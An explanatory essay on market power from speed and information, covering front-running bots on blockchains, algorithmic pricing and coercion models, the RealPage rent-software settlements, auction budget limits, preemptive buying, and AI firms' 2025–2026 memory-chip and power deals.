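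Private trades on Ethereum also become visible when a block arrives too late and the network discards it. Anyone can then read the trades in it while they wait for another block. This exposed 2,875 victims. When a trade was visible only in the discarded block, few bots were looking for it. The typical attack earned $37 after fees, and fees paid to get into the right place in the block took 11% of the bots' earnings. When the trade also reappeared in the public mempool, many bots competed to attack it. Those fees then took 76% of the bots' earnings, and the typical profit was one cent. Competition between bots therefore moves most of the money to block producers and returns none of it to the victim.

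Trades on Tron wait in a public queue and run in order of arrival, which is meant to stop anyone from jumping ahead. Tron has said that this blocks about 98% of front-running and that most of the remaining attempts fail. But for the 12 bots in the study, between 74% and 96% of attacks were profitable. The bots probably connected to many computers on the network, saw each trade early and got their own to the block producer first, though the data can't confirm this. If so, Tron's rule led front-runners to compete on speed instead of fees.

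In August 2023, a software fault on Base made pending trades visible for about two weeks, and one bot took advantage of it. But hiding trades doesn't protect traders if their trades are predictable. In February 2025, another bot apparently didn't need to see pending trades. Three accounts were exchanging a similar amount for a new token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times in total, and the bot bought each token before the next trade arrived.

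### What finding no attacks means

It is hard to credit Arbitrum's and Monad's clean records to better protection, because Arbitrum's design is similar to Base's and Monad's is similar to Solana's. Monad had been running for only seven months when the study ended, and attacks on Solana became frequent only years after its launch. The study also excluded bots with fewer than 100 attacks, to avoid mistaking ordinary trading for sandwiching, so it would have missed occasional attackers.

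Gogol and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Arbitrum, Base and three other networks with private queues, using data from January to September 2025. They found that more than 95% of apparent sandwich attacks were false positives, and that most of the suspected attackers lost money. On these networks, a bot can't guarantee that its two trades will land on either side of the victim's. They estimated its chance of success at 5% to 20%, which makes small trades not worth attacking. However, their method only compared trades within the same block. The bot that predicted the three accounts on Base was active during this period, but it always traded in different blocks from its victims, so this method could not have found it.

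Private trades do seem harder to attack. Over the same three years, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public Ethereum trades, about 58 times as many as on private ones. Of the attacks on private trades, 8% made no profit, compared with 1% of those on public trades. These differences may again largely reflect who trades privately. But the higher failure rate is what one would expect if the bots often had to place their trades without knowing exactly where the victim's would land.

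### Prediction markets

A contract on a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Bots can make money there by being faster than other traders or by forecasting better, and the losses from each can look alike.

Suppose a trader correctly believes that a football team has a 40% chance of winning and offers to sell contracts at 42 cents. The team scores, and its chance rises to 70%. A bot that receives the score a second early buys at 42 cents before the trader can cancel. The trader loses 28 cents per contract because the bot was faster. The forecast was right when the trader made the offer, and the trader would have changed the offer in time if everyone had received the news together. A second trader wrongly believes before the match that the team's chance is 60% and buys contracts at 55 cents. This trader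 expects to gain 5 cents on each but will lose 15 on average, however slow the other side is. Pausing the market for a minute after every goal would prevent the first trader's loss but not the second's.

Some bots can profit without a forecast. One person might be selling a contract for 46 cents that pays $1 if the team wins, while another is selling one for 51 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bot can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. At least one seller has charged too little, but the 3-cent profit doesn't reveal whether that seller was slow to update a price or wrong about the match. Looking at prices just after many such trades would help distinguish the two. A seller who was merely slow would usually have raised the price within seconds, whereas one with a bad forecast would have kept offering the contract too cheaply.

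### Separating knowledge from speed

Researchers could use the London messages to measure what speed is worth to traders who already know that a quote is stale. Sometimes a market maker's cancellation and a rival's order reach the exchange almost simultaneously, and small random delays in the exchange's equipment decide which is processed first. Comparing market makers who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would show how much being late cost them, since both groups had noticed the stale quote and tried to cancel it.

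Measuring the value of knowledge requires the opposite comparison, between people who are equally well equipped but not equally well informed. A company that makes blockchain wallets could run such a trial by dividing its users at random into four groups:

| | No explanation of sandwich attacks | Explanation and personal risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public routing | Group A | Group B |
| Private routing | Group C | Group D |

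The wallet would have to keep each user on the assigned route during the trial. Otherwise some people in group B would switch to private routing, and the trial would measure the combined value of the explanation and private routing. Users could still change their slippage tolerance, split up their trades or decide not to trade. The company would compare the prices users got with the prices quoted just beforehand. It would also need to count failed and abandoned trades, because users gain little from avoiding attacks if they don't complete their trades.

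Comparing groups A and B would show how much knowing about the bots helps people whose trades the bots can see, and comparing A and C would show how much private routing helps people who have been told nothing. If B did nearly as well as C, most sandwich losses would come from a lack of information, and a clear warning would be a cheap way to prevent them. If B did no better than A, warnings would do little for people whose trades remained visible. Group D would show whether people with private routing still benefit from an explanation, as the users who trusted Solana's marker might have benefited from one.

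## Whether faster pricing software can dictate terms to an informed rival

A market maker with an out-of-date quote loses money to faster traders. A shop that changes its prices more slowly than its competitors loses sales, but may still earn more than it would if all the shops were equally slow. Both it and its faster rivals can end up charging customers higher prices.

### Five retailers with different software

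Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied allergy medicines sold online by Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They collected prices every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. The paper calls the retailers A to E without saying which is which:

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
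| B | At any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, in the early morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers respond to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often.

Slower retailers might also charge more because they have higher costs or less price-conscious customers. Brown and MacKay compared different pack sizes and concluded that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason. But five retailers are too few to rule out differences between their customers.

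The researchers also fitted a model of competition to the data. In this model, the differences in speed raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where all five retailers set prices simultaneously. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 4%. Because these figures depend on the researchers' explanation being right, they estimate the size of the effect but don't prove that it exists.

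### Why the slower seller charges more

Undercutting a faster rival is pointless if the rival will immediately cut its price too. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the number of units each sells equals 1 minus its own price plus the other's price. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 1, sells 1 unit and earns 1.

Now let one seller respond instantly to the other. If the slow seller charges *p*, the fast seller's most profitable reply is (1 + *p*)/2. The slow seller can work this out, so it expects to earn

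*p*(1 − *p* + (1 + *p*)/2) = *p*(3 − *p*)/2,

which is highest when *p* = 1.5. The fast seller then charges 1.25. The slow seller's sales fall to 0.75 units, but it earns 1.125, which is 12.5% more than before. The fast seller sells 1.25 units and earns about 1.56, or 56% more.

In a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown write that slower sellers in this position have, in effect, "given up" on competing on price, without any agreement between the firms. The slow seller here has accurate beliefs and chooses its best reply. It loses the contest for customers but wouldn't want to catch up, because if it could set prices as often as its rival, both would go back to charging 1 and its profit would fall by 11%. Fast pricing can also be inexpensive. In March 2021, one supplier of pricing software charged $79 a month for hourly updates and $249 for responses within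 90 seconds.

### A threat written into software

The fast seller in this example only reacts. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider one that also uses its software to threaten its rival. In the main version of their model, the slow seller knows exactly what the threat is and cares only about its profit until it can next change its price. This rules out ordinary collusion, where firms give up some profit now because they expect to gain later.

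Two quantities describe the software:

- **Speed (α)** is the share of the slow seller's pricing period that remains once the fast seller has responded. If the fast seller can change its price every 15 minutes and the slow one every hour, α is ¾.
- **Commitment (βγ)** combines two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, γ, is the probability that the fast seller is still bound by its current program when the next period begins. The second, β, is how much it values the next period's profit compared with this one's. If prices change daily and the seller rewrites its program about once a month, γ is about 0.97.

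The fast seller chooses a target price for itself and another for its rival. Its program begins each period at its own target and stays there if the rival charges the other target. If the rival charges anything else, the program switches to the fast seller's most profitable reply. The slow seller obeys if its profit from doing so is at least

(1 − α) × profit before the response + α × profit after it,

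calculated for the best price it could charge instead. The fast seller therefore looks for the targets that earn it the most among those its rival would accept.

In the paper's numerical example, each seller has no costs and sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. The table shows what happens when speed and commitment are each either absent or as high as possible:

| Fast seller's software has | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
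|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

If the software commits a seller to a price but doesn't let it reprice faster, the rival has the advantage. The seller sets a fairly high price and can't respond when the rival charges slightly less and takes some of its customers. In the Stackelberg game described earlier, by contrast, the firm that committed first earned more because it committed to an output, and the follower had to reduce its own.

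Speed without commitment gains the fast seller little more, because its rival has no reason to trust it to keep to its target price. If the slow seller charged 2.15, the fast seller would earn 1.21 at its target of 1.93 but could earn 1.44 by dropping its price to 1.38, which would leave the slow seller with 0.17. The slow seller can foresee this, so it won't charge 2.15 unless something holds the fast seller to 1.93.

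When the fast seller has both speed and commitment, the slow seller can trust the program and has no time to get around it. If the fast seller kept its price at 1.93 regardless, the slow seller would cut its own to 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the program responds before anyone can buy at the lower price, so the most the slow seller can earn by disobeying is 0.76, the same as it earns by obeying and charging 2.15.

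The threat can work without being instant. With full commitment and α above about 0.5, the fast seller earns more than half of what a perfect cartel would. When α is below about 0.4, the fast seller earns less than the slow one. Additional competitors weaken the effect gradually, and prices are still 18% above the competitive level with ten slow rivals.

### Who loses

The slow seller loses more than half its sales but ends up with slightly more profit than under ordinary competition. This result depends on the punishment. Brown and MacKay also consider a milder program that matches a disobedient rival's price and a harsher one that cuts the fast seller's price to its costs. The next table shows the same example under each punishment, with full speed and commitment. The consumer surplus figures and the last row are calculated from the paper's demand formula.

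| If the slow seller disobeys, the fast seller | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no program (ordinary competition) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Matches its price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes its most profitable reply | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Cuts its price to cost | 1.49 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

A fast seller that could commit to the harshest punishment would leave its slow, informed rival with less than half its competitive profit. Carrying out the threat would leave the fast seller with no profit for as long as the punishment lasted, but it would never have to do so. The rival's protection would then be its option to leave the market, which it would take if it could earn more than 0.33 elsewhere.

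Buyers lose in every version. Under the main version's punishment, their surplus falls by 1.27, while the two sellers together gain only 0.47. The rest is lost because people buy less. Buyers are slightly worse off than they would be under a cartel of the two sellers, which would charge 2 for each product. The fast seller pushes its rival's price above 2 to draw more customers to itself.

### A rival that doesn't know about the program

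Brown and MacKay also consider a slow seller that knows nothing about the algorithm, or even that it has a competitor. It tries a price, sees whether its profit rises or falls, and moves the price in the direction that raises profit. Economists call this gradient learning. If both sellers set prices simultaneously and learned this way, they would end up charging the competitive price of 1.

Here the fast seller uses a simpler rule, setting its price at a fixed fraction of its rival's, so the two prices rise and fall together. When the slow seller tries a lower price, it gains fewer customers than it otherwise would, and when it tries a higher price, it loses fewer. The slow seller gradually learns to charge more. In one simulation, where α was 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods.

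At full speed, the best fraction for the fast seller is about 92%. The slow seller ends up charging 1.73 and earning 0.87, and the fast seller earns 1.07. Although uninformed, the slow seller does better than the informed one did against the main version's threat, because the simpler rule is less demanding. Its price of 1.73 is already the most profitable reply to the rule, so the value of seeing the program's code is zero by the measure introduced at the start.

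### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred this from prices. They looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors. If at least two habits changed within four weeks, they counted the station as a user, as two of the researchers explain in a shorter article with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20% of stations met this test.

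Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted as a proxy for encouragement from its head office. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had.

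The German result counts against the idea that one fast seller can raise everyone's prices. If that were the main reason margins rose, they should have risen when only one of two stations had the software. Brown and MacKay acknowledge that the result suggests collusion, or commitment by both sides.

They also show how commitment by both sides could work, using the earlier example where competing sellers charge 1. Suppose each seller's program sets its price at 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.5, the cartel price in that example, and each seller earns 1.5. If one seller cut its price by 3 cents, the other would cut by 1 cent, which is just enough to make the first cut unprofitable. So a slow seller that acquires equally good software may well gain, while its customers pay more. But this result isn't guaranteed, because the same kind of rule can support many other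 prices, including competitive ones.

In the German markets where all stations had adopted the pricing software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This fits both explanations. It would help to know whether competing stations used the same software, but the data don't show which program each one had.

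### The petrol retailer that lost its data

Australia provides a more direct test of unequal speed. Until 2016, the country's five largest petrol retailers exchanged prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private platform called Informed Sources. The competition regulator sued because it suspected that they were using the platform to coordinate price rises. In a December 2015 settlement, Coles, one of the five, agreed to leave the platform, and it left in April 2016.

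The regulator expected this to increase competition. But Informed Sources began sending people to record the prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations every day. The other four retailers could still see most of Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer keep up with theirs. Coles still knew who its rivals were and could expect them to undercut it, but it had become slower to respond.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues measured the effects in Melbourne in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025). Coles changed its prices less often and raised its margin by 5.9 Australian cents a litre, while its rivals raised theirs by 3.4 cents, both increases of roughly half. Coles's market share fell by 33%, and its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45%.

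In the earlier two-seller example, the slow seller's profit rises by 12.5% and the fast seller's by 56%. Byrne and colleagues, who derive their predictions from the same type of model, estimated that Coles's daily profit rose by 4% and its rivals' by between 38% and 77%. Together, the retailers made about A$33 million more a year.

The margins come from daily prices at individual stations, but the profit figures also depend on a model of where drivers buy fuel. The study shows that some models of collusion predict the same pattern, so it can't fully separate the effect of Coles's slowness from a change in how the retailers colluded. The episode is still good evidence that slowing down one informed competitor can raise prices throughout a market. It is weaker evidence for coercion, because nobody needed to threaten Coles to produce this result.

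If one retailer's departure from the platform made prices rise, the retailers had a reason to leave earlier. Byrne and colleagues suggest that none did because each would have preferred a rival to leave, since those who stay gain more. In their follow-up paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), they warn that removing only one firm from such a platform may not stop coordination. Early results reported in the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) suggest that cutting off more than one firm might.

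### Landlords who share software

Competitors may not need to watch one another's prices if the same company advises them on what to charge. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. The US Justice Department and eight states brought their own case in August 2024. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, they alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and had features designed to limit rent cuts.

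Lawyers call an arrangement like this "hub-and-spoke" collusion, because the firms coordinate through a third party. A renter who understood it perfectly could still turn down an overpriced flat, but refusing would help little if the landlords of similar flats nearby used the same software.

The renters' case ended in a settlement, which the court approved in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement totals $359,925,000, according to its official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The money is for people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether they had broken the law.

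RealPage also agreed to settle the government's case in November 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the proposed terms would require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data to determine rents and stop training its software on data from active leases. The government was still defending this agreement in court in May 2026, as Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. By then, a judge had approved a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar. In June, another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million.

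The proposed terms would limit what the software can do, so they could help renters who have never heard of it. They would also apply to all of RealPage's customers, which makes them less likely to create the kind of imbalance that followed Coles's departure. A large landlord would still have more data of its own than a small one.

### Telling shoppers about the algorithm

New York has tried giving information to customers instead. Under a state law that took effect in November 2025, a business that sets a shopper's price with an algorithm that uses their personal data must generally display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The business doesn't have to state in the notice which data it used, what other people pay, or whether this shopper's price is higher or lower than usual.

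A shopper who sees the notice can look for the same product elsewhere, or check whether the price changes when they log out. If checking takes $2 worth of time and saves $10 when the price is inflated, it is worthwhile only if the shopper thinks the chance of an inflated price is above 20%. A notice that raised the shopper's estimate from 10% to 40% would change the expected result of checking from a $1 loss to a $2 gain. But if the notice appeared beside almost every price, shoppers would learn little from it about which prices to check. And if every shop had raised its price, checking would save them nothing.

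It isn't clear whether the notice has changed what New Yorkers pay. The notice also doesn't apply to software that responds only to rivals' prices, as in Brown and MacKay's models, because such software doesn't need personal data.

Experience with petrol prices gives some reason to be cautious about relying on disclosure, although the information disclosed was different. The Australian settlement also required Informed Sources to offer its data on commercial terms to makers of price-comparison apps. Almost nothing changed, partly because few drivers used such apps. In Germany, stations' prices were already public when pricing software arrived, and margins still rose. Clark and Ershov point out that public prices also give the software data to learn from and let it monitor competitors perfectly.

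MacKay and Brown suggest that regulators could instead limit how quickly firms react to one another, for example by having them all change prices once a day. Like batch auctions on a stock exchange, this would reduce the advantage of speed without requiring customers to do anything. But it would make sellers slower to adjust when their costs or demand changed. MacKay and Brown say that more research is needed to weigh that drawback against the benefits.

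## Whether money wins auctions and scarce supplies when both sides know the value

Having more money can be an advantage even when speed doesn't matter. In an auction, a bidder can take weeks to work out exactly what an item is worth and still lose to somebody who values it more or has more cash. Phone and computer makers have been in a similar position since late 2025, competing with AI companies for memory chips.

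### Bidding with a limited budget

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder with enough cash should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price they pay if they win, and they might lose an item they could have bought for less than it's worth to them. The only extra auctions they could win by bidding more are those where they would overpay. A bidder who has less cash than the item is worth to them should bid all their cash.

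Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a small firm with 60 in cash, and 80 to a large firm with 90 in cash. The small firm bids 60 and the large firm bids 80, so the large firm wins and pays 60, the small firm's bid, although the small firm would have made better use of the licence. The small firm's best bid is 60 whatever its rival does, so learning more about the rival would not help it. A loan of 40 would let it bid 100, win at a price of 80 and gain 20.

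Now suppose the licence is worth 120 to the large firm, which has enough cash to bid that much. A loan no longer helps the small firm, because it would have to pay 120 to win a licence that is worth only 100 to it. It loses because the licence is worth less to it, not because it is short of cash. The two cases look the same to an outsider, since the richer firm wins in both.

In the first case, nobody lends the small firm the money, perhaps because no bank can check that the licence is worth 100 or trust the firm to repay. The firm then loses because it lacks money, and it lacks money because of what the bank doesn't know.

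The form of the auction can make a tight budget matter less. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that when bidders have absolute spending limits, first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, raise more money on average and create more total surplus than second-price auctions. Suppose two bidders each have 60 in cash and a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each knows only their own value. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half their value, so nobody bids more than 50 and the limit of 60 never matters. In a second-price auction, both bid 60 whenever both values are above 60, which happens 16% of the time. The auctioneer then draws lots, so half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The seller earns 31.2 on average, compared with 33.3 in the first-price auction.

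This protection fails if the large firm knows that the small firm has only 60, because it can then bid slightly more than 60 in a first-price auction and win again. The small firm would be better off if the large firm's beliefs were less accurate.

### A small stake that deters other bidders

When companies compete to take over another company, one of them may already own some of its shares, called a toehold. A bidder with a 10% toehold has to buy only the other 90%, and if it loses, it sells its 10% to the winner. It has a reason to keep bidding even when it expects to lose, because each dollar added to the price of the whole company then earns it 10 cents.

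The direct effect of a toehold on the bidding is small. Bulow, Huang and Klemperer (1998), in *Toeholds and Takeovers*, found a much larger indirect effect when the company would be worth the same to either bidder but neither knows exactly how much. The winner of such an auction is often whoever overestimated the value most, a problem known as the winner's curse. A rival who knows that the toeholder is bidding aggressively bids more cautiously, because outbidding such an opponent is likely to mean paying too much. The toeholder can then bid more aggressively still, since beating a cautious rival is weaker evidence of having overestimated the value.

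In the simplest version of the model, where both bidders have toeholds, each bidder's chance of winning equals its share of the two toeholds combined. Consider a bidder with a toehold of *s* who is deciding whether to stay in while the price rises by another dollar. If the rival stays in too, the bidder can sell its own shares for *s* dollars more. If the rival quits, the bidder has to buy the company and overpays by some amount *L*. The right time to quit is when these balance:

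*s* = (chance that the rival quits during that dollar) × *L*.

At any given price, *L* is the same for both bidders. So if one has a toehold of 10% and the other 1%, the bidder with 1% is always ten times as likely to quit next, and the bidder with 10% wins ten times out of eleven. Toeholds of 1% and 0.1% would give the same odds.

The smaller holder may understand all of this and still have no better strategy than caution. But if both bidders knew that the company was worth exactly 100, the smaller holder could safely bid up to 100, and the winner's curse would disappear. A toehold is therefore most useful against a rival who understands the contest but doesn't know what the company is worth.

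Few bidders use this advantage. In *The Toehold Puzzle*, Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn examined over ten thousand initial takeover bids and found that toeholds had declined since the early 1980s and become surprisingly rare. They remained the norm in hostile bids, which the target's managers oppose. The paper's explanation is that toeholds impose costs on the target, which leads some targets to turn the bidder away. A bidder who needs the managers' cooperation may do better without one.

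### Paying to keep a resource from an entrant

A company may also buy something mainly to keep it from a competitor. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, 1982) shows why an established monopolist may be willing to pay more than a new competitor for the same patent. The argument applies to any resource that a competitor would need to enter the market.

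Let *M* be the incumbent's profit if it remains a monopolist, *D* its profit if the entrant gets the resource, and *E* the entrant's profit in that case. The incumbent will pay up to *M* − *D* for the resource, and the entrant will pay up to *E*. The incumbent therefore wins if

*M* − *D* > *E*, or equivalently *M* > *D* + *E*.

If monopoly profit is 100 and each firm would earn 40 as one of two competitors, the incumbent will pay up to 60 for the resource and the entrant up to 40. The incumbent gets it for about 40 and keeps about 60, which is 20 more than it would have earned by letting the entrant in. It wins even if it has no more cash than the entrant and no use for the resource, because the two firms together would earn 20 less as competitors than the incumbent would earn alone. Knowing these figures lets the entrant avoid a pointless bid but doesn't help it win.

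The inequality can go the other way. If the entrant has a better product and would earn 70, it will outbid the incumbent.

Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the argument assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. In the example above, an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent, which would restore the monopoly and raise the two firms' total profit from 80 to 100. If they split the gain equally, each would end up with 50. Both would therefore be willing to spend up to 50 to get the patent first, so the firm that was better at research would have the advantage. Customers would face a monopoly either way, unless a competition authority blocked the sale.

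Another objection is that research is less predictable than an auction. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* places Gilbert and Newbery's model among those where an arbitrarily small advantage keeps a rival out. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied with a model in which the timing of discovery is uncertain. An incumbent then has less reason to hurry than an entrant, because the discovery would replace profits the incumbent already earns, while the entrant has none to lose. Reinganum concluded that the incumbent would patent the innovation less than half the time. This objection matters for research, but much less for buying chips or land, where a signed contract settles who gets them.

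The incumbent may also have to buy again when more of the resource appears. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) shows that this prospect can make the incumbent give up. Suppose a second, identical resource will go on sale before anyone earns any profit, that either resource is enough to enter the market, and that owning both adds nothing for a firm that already faces competition. If the incumbent buys the first, it will have to pay about 40 for the second and will keep 60. If it lets the entrant have the first, it earns 40. It will therefore pay no more than 20 for the first resource, so the entrant, which will pay 40, gets it. If there had been only one sale, the incumbent would have won it.

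The result depends on when new supply arrives and how long the industry lasts. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, considers two initially equal firms that bid for capacity one unit at a time. One firm ends up with all the capacity if, in the final stage, each additional unit adds more to profit than the one before. Lower production costs at larger factories are not enough to guarantee this outcome.

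### What AI companies agreed to buy

Many people suspect this kind of exclusion in AI companies' purchases of memory. DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Manufacturers make it on silicon discs called wafers, which they cut into chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor.

OpenAI (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest DRAM makers, planned to expand production for its Stargate data centres, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cited an estimate that that volume could be up to 40% of global production.

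The announcement wasn't a purchase of 40% of the world's memory, although people often describe it that way. SK Group (2025) described SK hynix's part as a letter of intent, with volumes still to be settled. The 40% figure was a production target, not a binding order, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026). The target may also be for several years away, since a South Korean presidential adviser spoke of OpenAI seeking the wafers in 2029. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul in October 2026, but a week later TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither company had announced a new memory deal.

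Other customers have signed firmer contracts. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Samsung had five-year supply agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing five more. NVIDIA (2026), which makes most AI processors, announced letters of intent with SK Group that included a long-term partnership to secure memory. Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027. SK hynix says its production is effectively accounted for through 2029, though Jie notes that this includes volumes still under negotiation.

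### What other buyers paid

The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped about 4% more memory than a year earlier but took in 369% more money, so the average price was about four and a half times as high. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%.

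Buyers expected much of this. In February, Evertiq (2026) reported that cloud companies were accepting higher prices to secure supply, so other buyers would probably have to pay more too to keep their share. In October, computer makers were still buying eagerly even though expensive components were hurting laptop sales, and they expected even less memory to be available in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Some server customers did better because their long-term contracts kept prices within a range.

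Samsung has the largest share of DRAM revenue, so its phone business is probably as well placed as any phone maker to understand the memory market. Yet in the third quarter, when Samsung as a whole made a record operating profit of about $80 billion, the division that makes its phones reported a loss.

The winners have paid heavily too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Their money gets them the chips, but much of the benefit goes to the manufacturers.

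The manufacturers may have contributed to the shortage. A lawsuit accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the third large producer, of colluding to raise prices by holding back consumer memory. A California judge refused to dismiss it in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026). The plaintiffs point out, for instance, that all three companies began at about the same time to send customers nearly identical questionnaires about how they planned to use their chips. The court has not decided whether the accusation is true. If it is, phone and computer makers lost partly because sellers coordinated, and not only because other buyers were richer.

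### How supply responded

Higher prices normally lead manufacturers to produce more, but a memory factory takes years to build. In the meantime, manufacturers have mostly moved existing production to the customers who pay most. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) describes how Samsung switched some factories from storage chips to DRAM and how Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

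Long-term contracts reduce the supply left for other buyers. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the supply-demand imbalance to worsen in 2027 as manufacturers sign more of these contracts. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two or three quarters. Total shipments were still growing slightly, so this forecast probably refers to the supply left for customers without long-term contracts.

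Smaller producers have begun to make up the shortfall. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), sales rose at Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, which make older types of memory, and the Chinese producer CXMT earned more from servers than from phones for the first time. Some customers switched to modules with less memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that prices will rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 but by no more than 5% in each of that year's last two quarters.

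### Buying to use and buying to exclude

A company that buys memory chips leaves fewer for other buyers, whether it wants to use the chips or keep them from others. If nobody else wanted the chips, a company that needed them would still buy them, at a lower price, but the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's example would buy nothing, since it has no use for the resource.

Burch argues that OpenAI might be buying more memory wafers than it needs in order to keep memory out of people's phones and laptops. People could run AI models on those devices instead of paying OpenAI, but only if the devices had enough memory. OpenAI would get 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, and Burch estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate cluster would need only about 3 million.

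The comparison is weak because it treats a production target as a contract and compares a full year's output with the needs of a single cluster. Burch's estimate also contains an arithmetic error, since 3 million processor boards at half a wafer each would need 1.5 million wafers, not 3 million. Burch acknowledges a simpler explanation, that OpenAI is preparing for future needs.

Exclusion would also be expensive. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so buying 40% of their output would cost roughly $320 billion a year at those prices, or about $70 billion at the prices of a year earlier. OpenAI would pay for all of it, but every company that sells AI over the internet would share the benefit. As in Krishna's model, OpenAI would also have to buy more whenever a new factory opened.

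Altman said on a podcast in autumn 2026 that it was "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, which gave critics some encouragement. He later said that people had taken the remark out of context. But a company that wanted memory for its own data centres could easily hold the same opinion. SK hynix reports that customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, as one would expect if many companies wanted memory to use, though some may be inflating their orders because they expect to get only part of them.

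Evidence of exclusion would include contracts that forbid a manufacturer from supplying particular rivals, or large stocks of memory that a company neither used nor resold while prices were high. Unused stock is not proof of exclusion, however, because a data centre may have its chips before it has electricity.

### Electricity and grid connections

AI companies have also signed long contracts for power. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042. Susquehanna was already running, so the deal leaves less power for other customers unless someone builds more. Google's agreement that October will help reopen the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. This adds to the total supply, so other customers may lose nothing.

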